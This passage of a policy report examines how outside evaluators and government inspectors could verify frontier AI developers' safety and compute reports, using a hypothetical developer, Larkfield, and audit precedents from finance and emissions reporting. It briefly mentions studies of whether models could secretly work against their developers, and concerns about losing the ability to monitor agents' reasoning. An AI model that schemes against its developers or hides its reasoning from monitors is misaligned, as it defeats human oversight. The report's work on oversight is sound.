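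American rules make the lead partner on a listed company's audit step aside after five years, and EU rules generally make large listed companies change audit firms after ten. Such rotation limits friendships between auditors and the company, but a new team may need months to learn how Larkfield's systems work. If Larkfield chooses the replacement, it gets another chance to find someone lenient. Rotating individual staff within an assigned organization would probably keep more of the expertise.

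### How many people can do the work

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. More money alone may therefore not produce more verifiers quickly.

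METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Two METR employees and a contractor reviewed the Hugging Face attack, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the review.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has nonetheless questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that under accountants' rules, METR would probably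 have to withdraw from the work.

This seems a fair description of the risk, though METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence of independence. The disclosure shows how hard it is to find qualified verifiers without personal ties to AI companies in such a small field. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at one might exclude most of the people who understand the models.

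Commercial evaluators can grow faster. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Its customers include the developers whose models it tests, according to Inc. Russia, and its co-founder compares the arrangement to students paying to take a college entrance exam. The comparison is reasonable, but a company of 30 people could depend on a large AI developer's business far more than an exam board depends on one student's fee.

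How severe the shortage is depends on the job. Accounting firms could probably learn to check whether Larkfield's summary matches its logs, but adequacy assessments need people who understand how models fail. If eight large developers each needed a full-time team of six, they would need 48 people in total, roughly METR's entire staff. Chiodo would want larger teams, because he thinks an audit team has to match the development team role for role.

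### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies' promises to host outside evaluators are beginning to take effect. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

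These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on its access.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting company, will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

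Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria, meaning that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers at Faculty who run the project might worry more about losing it. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic seems to recognize the difficulty, since it wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

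OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

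One of Apollo's conditions is that it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The condition protects readers from gossip, and a careful verifier would want a second source anyway. But if Larkfield had the same agreement and had kept no log of the fifth test, the engineer's account alone would not be enough to include the test in the report.

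Working inside a company can also make evaluators less independent. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who visit only once a year form fewer friendships with the staff, but they also see less of the company.

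### The dismissals at OpenAI

A verifier needs the developer's employees to be willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. By his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he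 was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says its investigation found violations of its information policies and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

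Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation's evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the researchers may not know everything that OpenAI found. But employees can't follow a rule about talking to evaluators if they don't know what it allows. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from working with METR. That has not happened. METR was one of the four organizations that signed agreements in November.

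A law could reduce the uncertainty by protecting what employees tell an authorized verifier. SB 53 protects covered employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list outside verifiers. Under such a law, Larkfield could still require the verifier to keep the company's secrets, but it could not punish an engineer for answering the verifier's questions.

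### Could government inspectors do it instead?

One reply is that the government should verify the reports itself, as the Commerce Department does with exporters. A government inspector does not need Larkfield's business and can have a legal right to enter its premises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that officials can carry out recurring inspections even when companies pay most of the cost. It stations at least two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry.

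The immediate obstacle to government verification is staffing. California's small budget for handling SB 53 reports would not pay for many people who could also get jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI. Even the European AI Office, which has legal powers over developers, pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. The British and American government testers who found problems in unreleased models worked largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials a routine right to inspect Larkfield's logs or interview its engineers.

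A legislature could fix both obstacles by providing the money and the powers. But more inspectors would not necessarily improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves, and the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. AI regulators would likewise need to act on what their inspectors found.

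Officials can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, claimed that her superiors fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But her secret recordings of meetings led to a Senate hearing on whether the Fed was too deferential to banks.

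For the next few years, a mixed arrangement looks more realistic. The state would choose the verifier, pay it from a pooled fee and guarantee its access. A small team of officials would recheck a random sample of the verifier's work, without telling it in advance which tests they would repeat. A dozen good inspectors would be too few to verify every report from every developer, but they could repeat one test in ten.

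## Checking reports of computing power

A team that can repeat only one safety test in ten might still be able to check every compute report. A compute report states a quantity that anyone with the right inputs can recalculate in minutes. Unlike an adequacy assessment, this calculation should give two competent people roughly the same answer. That might justify a lighter rule for compute reports than for safety reports. The hard parts are getting the inputs from the developer and deciding which computation to count.

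### Two ways to estimate training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the first formula:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

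The formula includes only active parameters, because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. It leaves out details such as the extra work that long texts require, but these rarely change the result much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

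The second formula starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

Developers guard the inputs to the first formula because the size of a model and its training data are valuable to competitors. The hardware formula uses facts that are usually less sensitive, and a cloud provider can confirm some of them. But it counts everything the chips did, so it can't separate one training technique from another. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware formula but ask developers for both. The two usually give similar results, and even when outsiders have to guess some inputs, the results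 differ by at most a factor of two.

### A model close to the threshold

Suppose Larkfield trains a new model for 30 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 30 percent utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 × 0.30 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 operations

This is below the 10^26 threshold, so the model is not yet a frontier model and does not need a transparency report.

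Larkfield then uses 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts later training as well as the original run. The total is therefore about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, and the model is over the threshold.

A verifier should first check that the report includes the later training. It should then test utilisation, one of the four numbers in the hardware formula. Invoices show how many chips Larkfield has, the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, and job records show how long the run lasted. But utilisation comes from Larkfield's own monitoring software, and its highest plausible value is three times its lowest.

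| Utilisation | Original run | Total with later training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| 26% | 6.7 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.34 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 1.56 × 10^26 | 1.86 × 10^26 |

If Larkfield claimed 26 percent instead of 30, it would report a total below the threshold, and 26 percent is a perfectly ordinary figure.

The verifier also has to check that utilisation and peak speed refer to the same number format. Chips can typically do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If Larkfield trained in 8-bit and calculated its 30 percent utilisation from the 8-bit peak speed, but then multiplied it by the 16-bit peak speed, it would report half the true figure even though none of the inputs were made up.

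The first formula provides a check on these figures. If the model has 650 billion active parameters and Larkfield trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the formula also gives 7.8 × 10^25. If the data records instead showed 30 trillion tokens, the formula would give about 1.17 × 10^26, which would mean the chips had actually run at 45 percent.

### What counts towards the total

Two honest developers can report different totals if they count different things. The FRONTIER Act covers "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only the original run and any subsequent "substantial modification". A developer that improved its model through dozens of small updates might use the summary to argue that none of them was substantial. The bill's wording is better evidence of what counts, and it seems to include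 every round of fine-tuning. Adding a sentence to the bill that says so explicitly would prevent the argument.

The EU also requires developers to count the computing power they use to generate synthetic data (training material written by other models), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues would have left it out, because developers can reuse such data for other models and auditors often can't tell which model wrote it. The FRONTIER Act does not mention it. Two different totals for the same model could therefore both be correct.

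Training compute is also hard to count when a developer combines models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one larger system, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, mostly for practicality, but they acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by splitting its training among many components.

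Sometimes a different company does the later training. Under the EU's guidelines, that company generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The later training in Larkfield's example uses about 39 percent as much compute as the original run, so another company that did it would generally take on those duties.

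The FRONTIER Act would require the government to review its compute threshold at least every two years but would only let officials raise it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Some later training also improves a model while adding little to its total computation. Erben and colleagues calculate that one such step for Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the original model needed, but raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. An accurate compute report can therefore show reliably whether the law applies, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

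### What developers must tell the European Commission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Larkfield's run would cross it on the fourth day, but Larkfield would know well before then. Erben and colleagues think developers are typically certain one to three weeks before the main training begins, because they don't commit that many chips without a plan. They suggest an initial notice before training, a fuller one afterwards and another once the model is final.

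In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on what to count as computing power and how to use two formulas for calculating it. Developers must keep records of their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They may use either formula, but their results must be accurate to within 30 percent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

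A 30 percent margin makes no difference to Larkfield in Europe, where its model is far above the threshold at any plausible utilisation. In America, the original run was reported at 7.8 × 10^25, so the true figure could be just over the 10^26 threshold and still fall within the margin. A fixed margin does not account for the greater checking that figures near a threshold need.

The EU can also question developers that claim to be below the threshold. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document its training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, and provide this information to the AI Office on request. The rules don't require an outside verifier, but the office can compare the numbers. American state officials have no equivalent documents to request.

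### The American proposal of 2024

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) on reporting computing power. It would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had conducted or planned to conduct within six months.

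They would also have reported any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had sufficiently fast connections between its machines. Larkfield's 100,000 chips reach exactly 10^20, so it would have needed one more chip to qualify.

After each notice, BIS would have sent questions about matters such as security and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies at first and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year from all of them combined.

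Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which the BIS proposal would have counted as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would have reported Larkfield's 1.08 × 10^26 operations as half that, 5.4 × 10^25.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises. But the proposed procedure consisted only of notices, questions and corrections, so BIS could have accepted every figure a company reported without seeing any logs.

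The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The requirement to report clusters is still worth copying, because it would have identified companies that could train a frontier model, including those that claimed they hadn't trained one.

### Reports attached to chip exports

Export controls still produce some reports about AI chips. A 2024 programme let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they might have had to submit regular reports and, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), admit American officials for on-site inspections. The programme would have been a useful precedent for site visits, but BIS abolished it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

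The rule that abolished it took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. That amount is roughly what 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

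BIS expects exporters to keep records of how each data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already in place can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them differently. Exporters now also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must file reports about them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

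Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The applicant must report how many of the same chips it has shipped to American customers and certify that the exports won't delay those customers' orders, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

These records can help a verifier find out who has chips and where, but they contain little information about how much computation went into a model. At Larkfield's speed and utilisation, 750 chips would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. The rules apply to exports, so they would not cover chips that Larkfield buys from an American supplier and uses in Texas.

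### The evidence a verifier can use

A verifier has to check the computing power that the developer reported for a training run and find out whether there were any unreported runs. The table shows how each kind of evidence helps.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | How many chips the developer owns, and of what type | What the chips did, and whether the developer rents others | Ordinary audit work |
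| Cloud provider's records | How many chips the developer rented, for how long and how they were connected | How much of the work was training, and whether other providers did some of it | Technically ready, but regulators may have no legal right to the records |
| Job logs | When a run started and ended, and its utilisation | Whether the logs are complete and unaltered | Ready now |
| Power use | Whether a data centre was busy at the claimed scale and on the claimed dates | Whether the chips were training a model or serving customers | Ready as a rough check |
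| Chip-based records | How much work each chip did | Which model the work was for | Basic counters exist, but tamper-evident records are still in development |

Cloud records are attractive because someone other than the developer keeps them. Providers already collect much of the data a check would need, because they use it for billing and monitoring performance. But billing data mostly gives an upper limit on training compute, and a developer can divide its work among several providers. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the records less independent. Erben and colleagues note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the AI Office would struggle to demand their data. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers for records to support their reports.

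Job logs contain the utilisation figure, but there are too many to read. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so each chip's log is full of interruptions. Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages, which is sensible as long as the verifier can choose some of the underlying raw logs and check them.

Electricity meters provide a rougher check. Suppose each of Larkfield's chips, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The cluster would then draw 140 megawatts and use about 100 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. If the data centre drew that much power for 45 days, Larkfield would have to explain the extra 15 days. It might have been using the chips to answer customers' questions, which also takes electricity.

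Chip-based records could eventually be the best evidence, because they would not depend on what the developer's staff chose to save. But today's tools can't separately measure the utilisation of two programs that share a chip, and tamper-evident records belong to AAL-4, the most distant of the audit levels Brundage and colleagues propose. So for the next few years, verifiers will mostly have to compare developers' logs with records that other people keep.

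Erben and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cannot rule out fraud unless someone independent has access to the hardware. They suggest treating the two formulas' results as implausibly far apart when they differ by more than a factor of ten. This test would catch only enormous errors. It would miss an understatement of 8 percent, which would be enough to put Larkfield's total below the threshold.

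Finding an unreported run is harder than checking a reported one. At 30 percent utilisation, Larkfield's cluster could perform about 9.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for 12 runs as large as the original one. A verifier that confirmed every detail of that run would know what the chips did for one month, but would still need an account of how the other eleven were divided among training, experiments and work for customers. Regulators can also look for models that perform much better than their reported compute would suggest, although the developer may have found a more efficient method.

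### Verifying the method once and sampling the figures

An initial certification makes more sense for compute reports than for safety reports. A verifier would visit Larkfield once to examine how it calculates its totals, including which kinds of training it counts, where it gets its utilisation figures and who can change the logs. In later years, the verifier would only need to sample the numbers Larkfield puts into the approved calculation, much as the Commerce Department traces some of an exporter's costs to its books.

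Checking a few random days works well when the total is far from the threshold. Suppose Larkfield's daily utilisation has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the verifier checks five random days. The average for those days will usually be within about 1.3 points of the true average for the run. The original run would have needed about 39 percent utilisation to cross the threshold by itself, which is very unlikely if the sample averages 30 percent.

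Checking a sample of days works badly when the total is close to the threshold. If Larkfield claims 26 percent utilisation and includes the later training, one more percentage point would bring its total to the threshold. Five days of logs can't establish utilisation that precisely, so the verifier should check all 30. A company with only 1,000 similar chips could not reach 10^26 operations in a year even at 60 percent utilisation, and a verifier could confirm this from its purchase and rental records without checking any logs.

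A new training method can make an approved calculation wrong even if Larkfield follows it exactly. Suppose the verifier approved the first formula when Larkfield trained its models almost entirely on existing text. In the later reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 trillion tokens of practice answers but learns from only 1 trillion of them. Generating the answers takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Learning from the selected tokens takes another 3.9 × 10^24, which brings the total to the 3 × 10^25 in the example.

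But the approved formula counts only the tokens the model learns from. Larkfield would report 3.9 × 10^24 for the later training and a total of 8.2 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Every number in the report would match the logs, so a verifier checking a sample would find nothing wrong. The hardware formula would reveal the missing computation, which is a good reason to require both formulas.

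Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the first formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such models. They based this on energy savings rather than a count of operations, so even experts don't yet have a settled way to count these simpler operations. Developers may also move to continuous training, in which a model never stops learning and there is no single run to report.

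Sampling can also fail more simply, when a developer opens a new data centre. If Larkfield starts training at a second site, logs from the first won't cover it. The new chips may have a different peak speed, and utilisation may differ because data has to travel between the sites. If Larkfield rents the second site, another company may hold some of the records. The verifier therefore needs a complete list of sites before it picks a sample, and should compare that list with purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills.

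The approval should lapse when Larkfield adopts a new kind of training, chip or data centre, at least if the change could affect whether a model is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that techniques responsible for less than 20 percent of the compute may not need detailed tracking. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but a 20 percent cutoff is too high for one just below it.

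The law should also require compute reports from companies somewhat below the threshold, since they have a reason to appear below it and would otherwise never file. Half the threshold, or 5 × 10^25 operations, would be a sensible starting level because the two formulas can differ by a factor of two. Each company would keep a running total for every model above that level. At the speed of its original run, Larkfield would cross 10^26 about nine days into the later training, and a verifier that sampled its figures once a year might not find out for months.

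## What recurring verification costs

Compute reports take little work to prepare. The Commerce Department's estimates for its 2024 proposal work out at roughly 330 hours a year for each company. Audits can take far more. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites an audit committee member at one American company who said auditors spent about 8,000 hours in 2024 just testing its financial controls.

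The verifier's fee is only one of the costs. Most of the others also return every year, though usually in a smaller form.

| Cost | First cycle | Later cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's fees | Learning how the developer works and examining everything once | Examining new models, reports and framework changes |
| Developer's staff time | Organizing records and explaining systems | Interviews, finding records and answering criticisms |
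| Computing for repeated tests | Setting up the tests securely | Running them on each new model |
| Delay | A wait before release, if the law requires verification first | The same wait for every release |
| Exposure of secrets | Vetting people and securing equipment | New secrets, and new people who see them |
| Supervision of verifiers | Writing standards and accrediting verifiers | Screening for conflicts and rechecking samples |
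| Duplicate audits | Working out where the laws overlap | A separate report under each law |

Staff time is easy to underestimate. If the verifier needs 40 Larkfield employees for ten days each, at $2,500 per employee per day, that adds $1 million to the company's costs. The engineers the verifier most wants to question are probably also the ones who would fix the problems it finds, so very frequent audits could slow safety work.

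Repeating tests may cost much less. If Larkfield's four cyberattack tests take 2,000 attempts in total, and each attempt uses $20 of computing, a verifier can repeat all four tests for $40,000. Tests in which an agent works for days are more expensive, but the verifier could choose to repeat only some of them.

Delay could cost more than everything else. Larkfield expects $10 million a month from its next model, so a six-week wait for a verifier would postpone $15 million in sales, and some customers might choose a rival in the meantime. Checking the report after the release would avoid this cost but leave the report unchecked for those six weeks.

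The risk of exposing secrets is harder to quantify. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarize it. A verifier that stays for years can keep using the same arrangements, but every replacement on its team is another person who could leak secrets.

Duplication is the easiest cost to avoid. Illinois will require an audit of framework compliance, and the federal and New York bills propose similar ones. Three separate audits at $5 million each would cost Larkfield $15 million. If one verifier did the shared work once, as part of a $5 million audit, and charged $1 million for each of two supplements, the total would be $7 million. American standards already require financial auditors to combine their audit of a company's controls with their audit of its accounts.

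### What listed companies pay

Those combined audits come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to make a yearly assessment of its financial controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. This resembles self-attestation. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion, which resembles verification in every cycle. Many smaller companies have to comply only with Section 404(a), so researchers can see what the outside audit adds.

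GAO looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b) between 2019 and 2023. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in its first year under the requirement. The median increase the following year was another $47,000, so fees did not fall back after the first audit. The sample does not represent all listed companies.

Internal costs can be larger. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with a single location spent about $700,000 a year on their own compliance work, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

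A study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog compared companies of similar size from 2004 to 2015. Those that complied with section 404(b) had 50 percent higher audit fees and 25 percent higher overheads than exempt ones. Overheads are a crude measure of compliance costs because they include many other expenses, but 25 percent of a company's overheads could easily exceed 50 percent of its audit fee.

Recurring audits can also take more hours and cost more over time. The company whose auditors spent 8,000 hours on controls in 2024 had an audit that took 3,000 hours on controls in 2012, and its fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The audit committee member blamed the demands of the board that inspects auditors, but the board's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right, because auditors who expect an inspection may document more than the standard requires.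 AI verifiers would probably do the same if officials rechecked their work.

### Whether the audits were worth it

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated the effects of exempting smaller companies from the outside audit. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some reported that their controls worked when they did not. Leaving these problems unfixed lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million, and failing to disclose them delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

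These figures favor the audits, but by less than they seem to. The delay in the fall in value mostly changed which shareholders bore the loss, so the full $935 million should not be counted as a cost of the exemption. The $388 million also excludes the staff time that exempt companies saved. Auditors' fees were almost half of what companies spent on section 404, by GAO's reading of a 2013 study, so the full saving might have approached twice $388 million. It was probably somewhat less, because exempt companies still had to pay for their managers' own assessment.

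Other evidence is mixed. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of small exempt companies had to make a material correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7 percent of the mid-sized companies that had the audit. The rate was 4 percent for young companies with a separate exemption. A low correction rate is only partly reassuring, because some errors may never be found.

Auditors often miss problems too. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had criticized the financial controls of 34 percent of these companies by the time of the misstatement. They had approved the controls of the rest, and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

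A few companies can account for most of the harm. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed an earlier exemption, it expected 358 companies to save a total of $75 million. A group of professors replied that corrections announced in 2018 by 11 of the companies due for exemption had cost shareholders more than $294 million, according to Governance Intelligence. On those figures, the audits would have had to prevent about a quarter of the losses to pay for themselves. That is demanding but possible if auditors catch a third of the problems early and companies then fix them.

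### Why the EPA checks greenhouse gas reports itself

The Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar choice in 2009, when it began to require annual greenhouse gas reports from large factories, power plants and fuel suppliers. Some commenters wanted third-party verifiers, who had found errors in reports under other programmes. Most companies that would have to report preferred that the agency check the reports, partly because this would cost them less.

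EPA (2009) chose self-certification, with checks by the agency. A company representative signs each report. The agency's software then compares the figures with those in the company's earlier reports and those from similar facilities, and officials ask about anything odd. The agency also planned to audit selected sites, with help from state officials or private verifiers under contract. A company has 45 days to correct an error after discovering it or hearing about it from the agency.

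The agency gave several reasons for not using third-party verifiers:

- Verification would take three to six months after a company filed its report, and the agency would still have to check that the results were consistent.
- The agency would have to write verification rules and accredit the verifiers, and might have to screen for conflicts of interest each time a company hired one.
- Annual verification of every facility would impose a substantial cost on companies.

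But the EPA also rejected self-certification without any checks, because the data would be less accurate and the public would trust it less. It said third-party verification could produce good data and might suit other programmes better.

The delay would be a serious problem for AI reports. Larkfield's first-quarter summary is due on April 30. If verification took three to six months, it would end between July 30 and October 30, the due dates of the next two summaries.

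However, the agency's cheaper method would not transfer well to AI. Software can spot a power plant's suspicious report because it can compare thousands of facilities that all report in tonnes. An AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen developers that run different tests on different models. Automated checks could help with compute reports, but they would not detect that Larkfield had omitted its fifth cyberattack test.

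### Full and lighter checks in California and Europe

California and the EU use third-party verifiers for greenhouse gas reports. In the EU's carbon market, an accredited verifier must check each company's emissions report every year. California requires a full verification, including a site visit, at least once every three years and generally allows a lighter check in the years between. A company needs a full verification sooner if it changes verifiers or if its last verifier found serious errors.

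Both places run carbon markets in which companies need a permit for every tonne they emit, so a company saves money by understating its emissions. This is a good reason to check more carefully, but it does not settle who should check. The EPA pointed out that its acid rain programme is also a permit market, and that self-certification with the agency's own audits had worked well there. Many of the power plants in that programme have meters that measure emissions continuously, which makes the agency's job much easier.

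California's cycle seems the better fit for AI. A full examination every year or two would suit Larkfield's procedures, which change slowly, and a lighter annual or quarterly check could cover the new reports. The lighter check would have to expand when Larkfield released a much more capable model, a kind of change that a power plant's verifier rarely faces.

In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end federal greenhouse gas reporting for 46 categories of emitters, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). It then moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March to October 2026. On October 14 it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, partly because its electronic reporting system would not be ready in time, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements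 Again*. Two environmental groups have sued over the latest delay, and EPA has not made a final decision on its proposal to end reporting.

This shows a weakness of having one agency collect the reports, run the software and do the checking, since all three can stop together. It is not evidence that the reports were inaccurate. An outside verifier could keep working through a dispute about a deadline or a computer system, but it would not solve the problem if the government repealed the duty to report.

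### What an audit of a frontier developer might cost

The price of an AI audit is much harder to estimate. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so there are no invoices yet for audits under that law. California's September 2025 fiscal analysis of SB 53 covered only the state's own work, because legislators had already removed the audit requirement. METR takes no payment from developers, so its reviews have no market price. The $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024 also had to pay for its other research.

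Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year in their testing project. That is far more than a compliance audit should cost, but the money would pay for testing models and safeguards, not for checking a year's reports.

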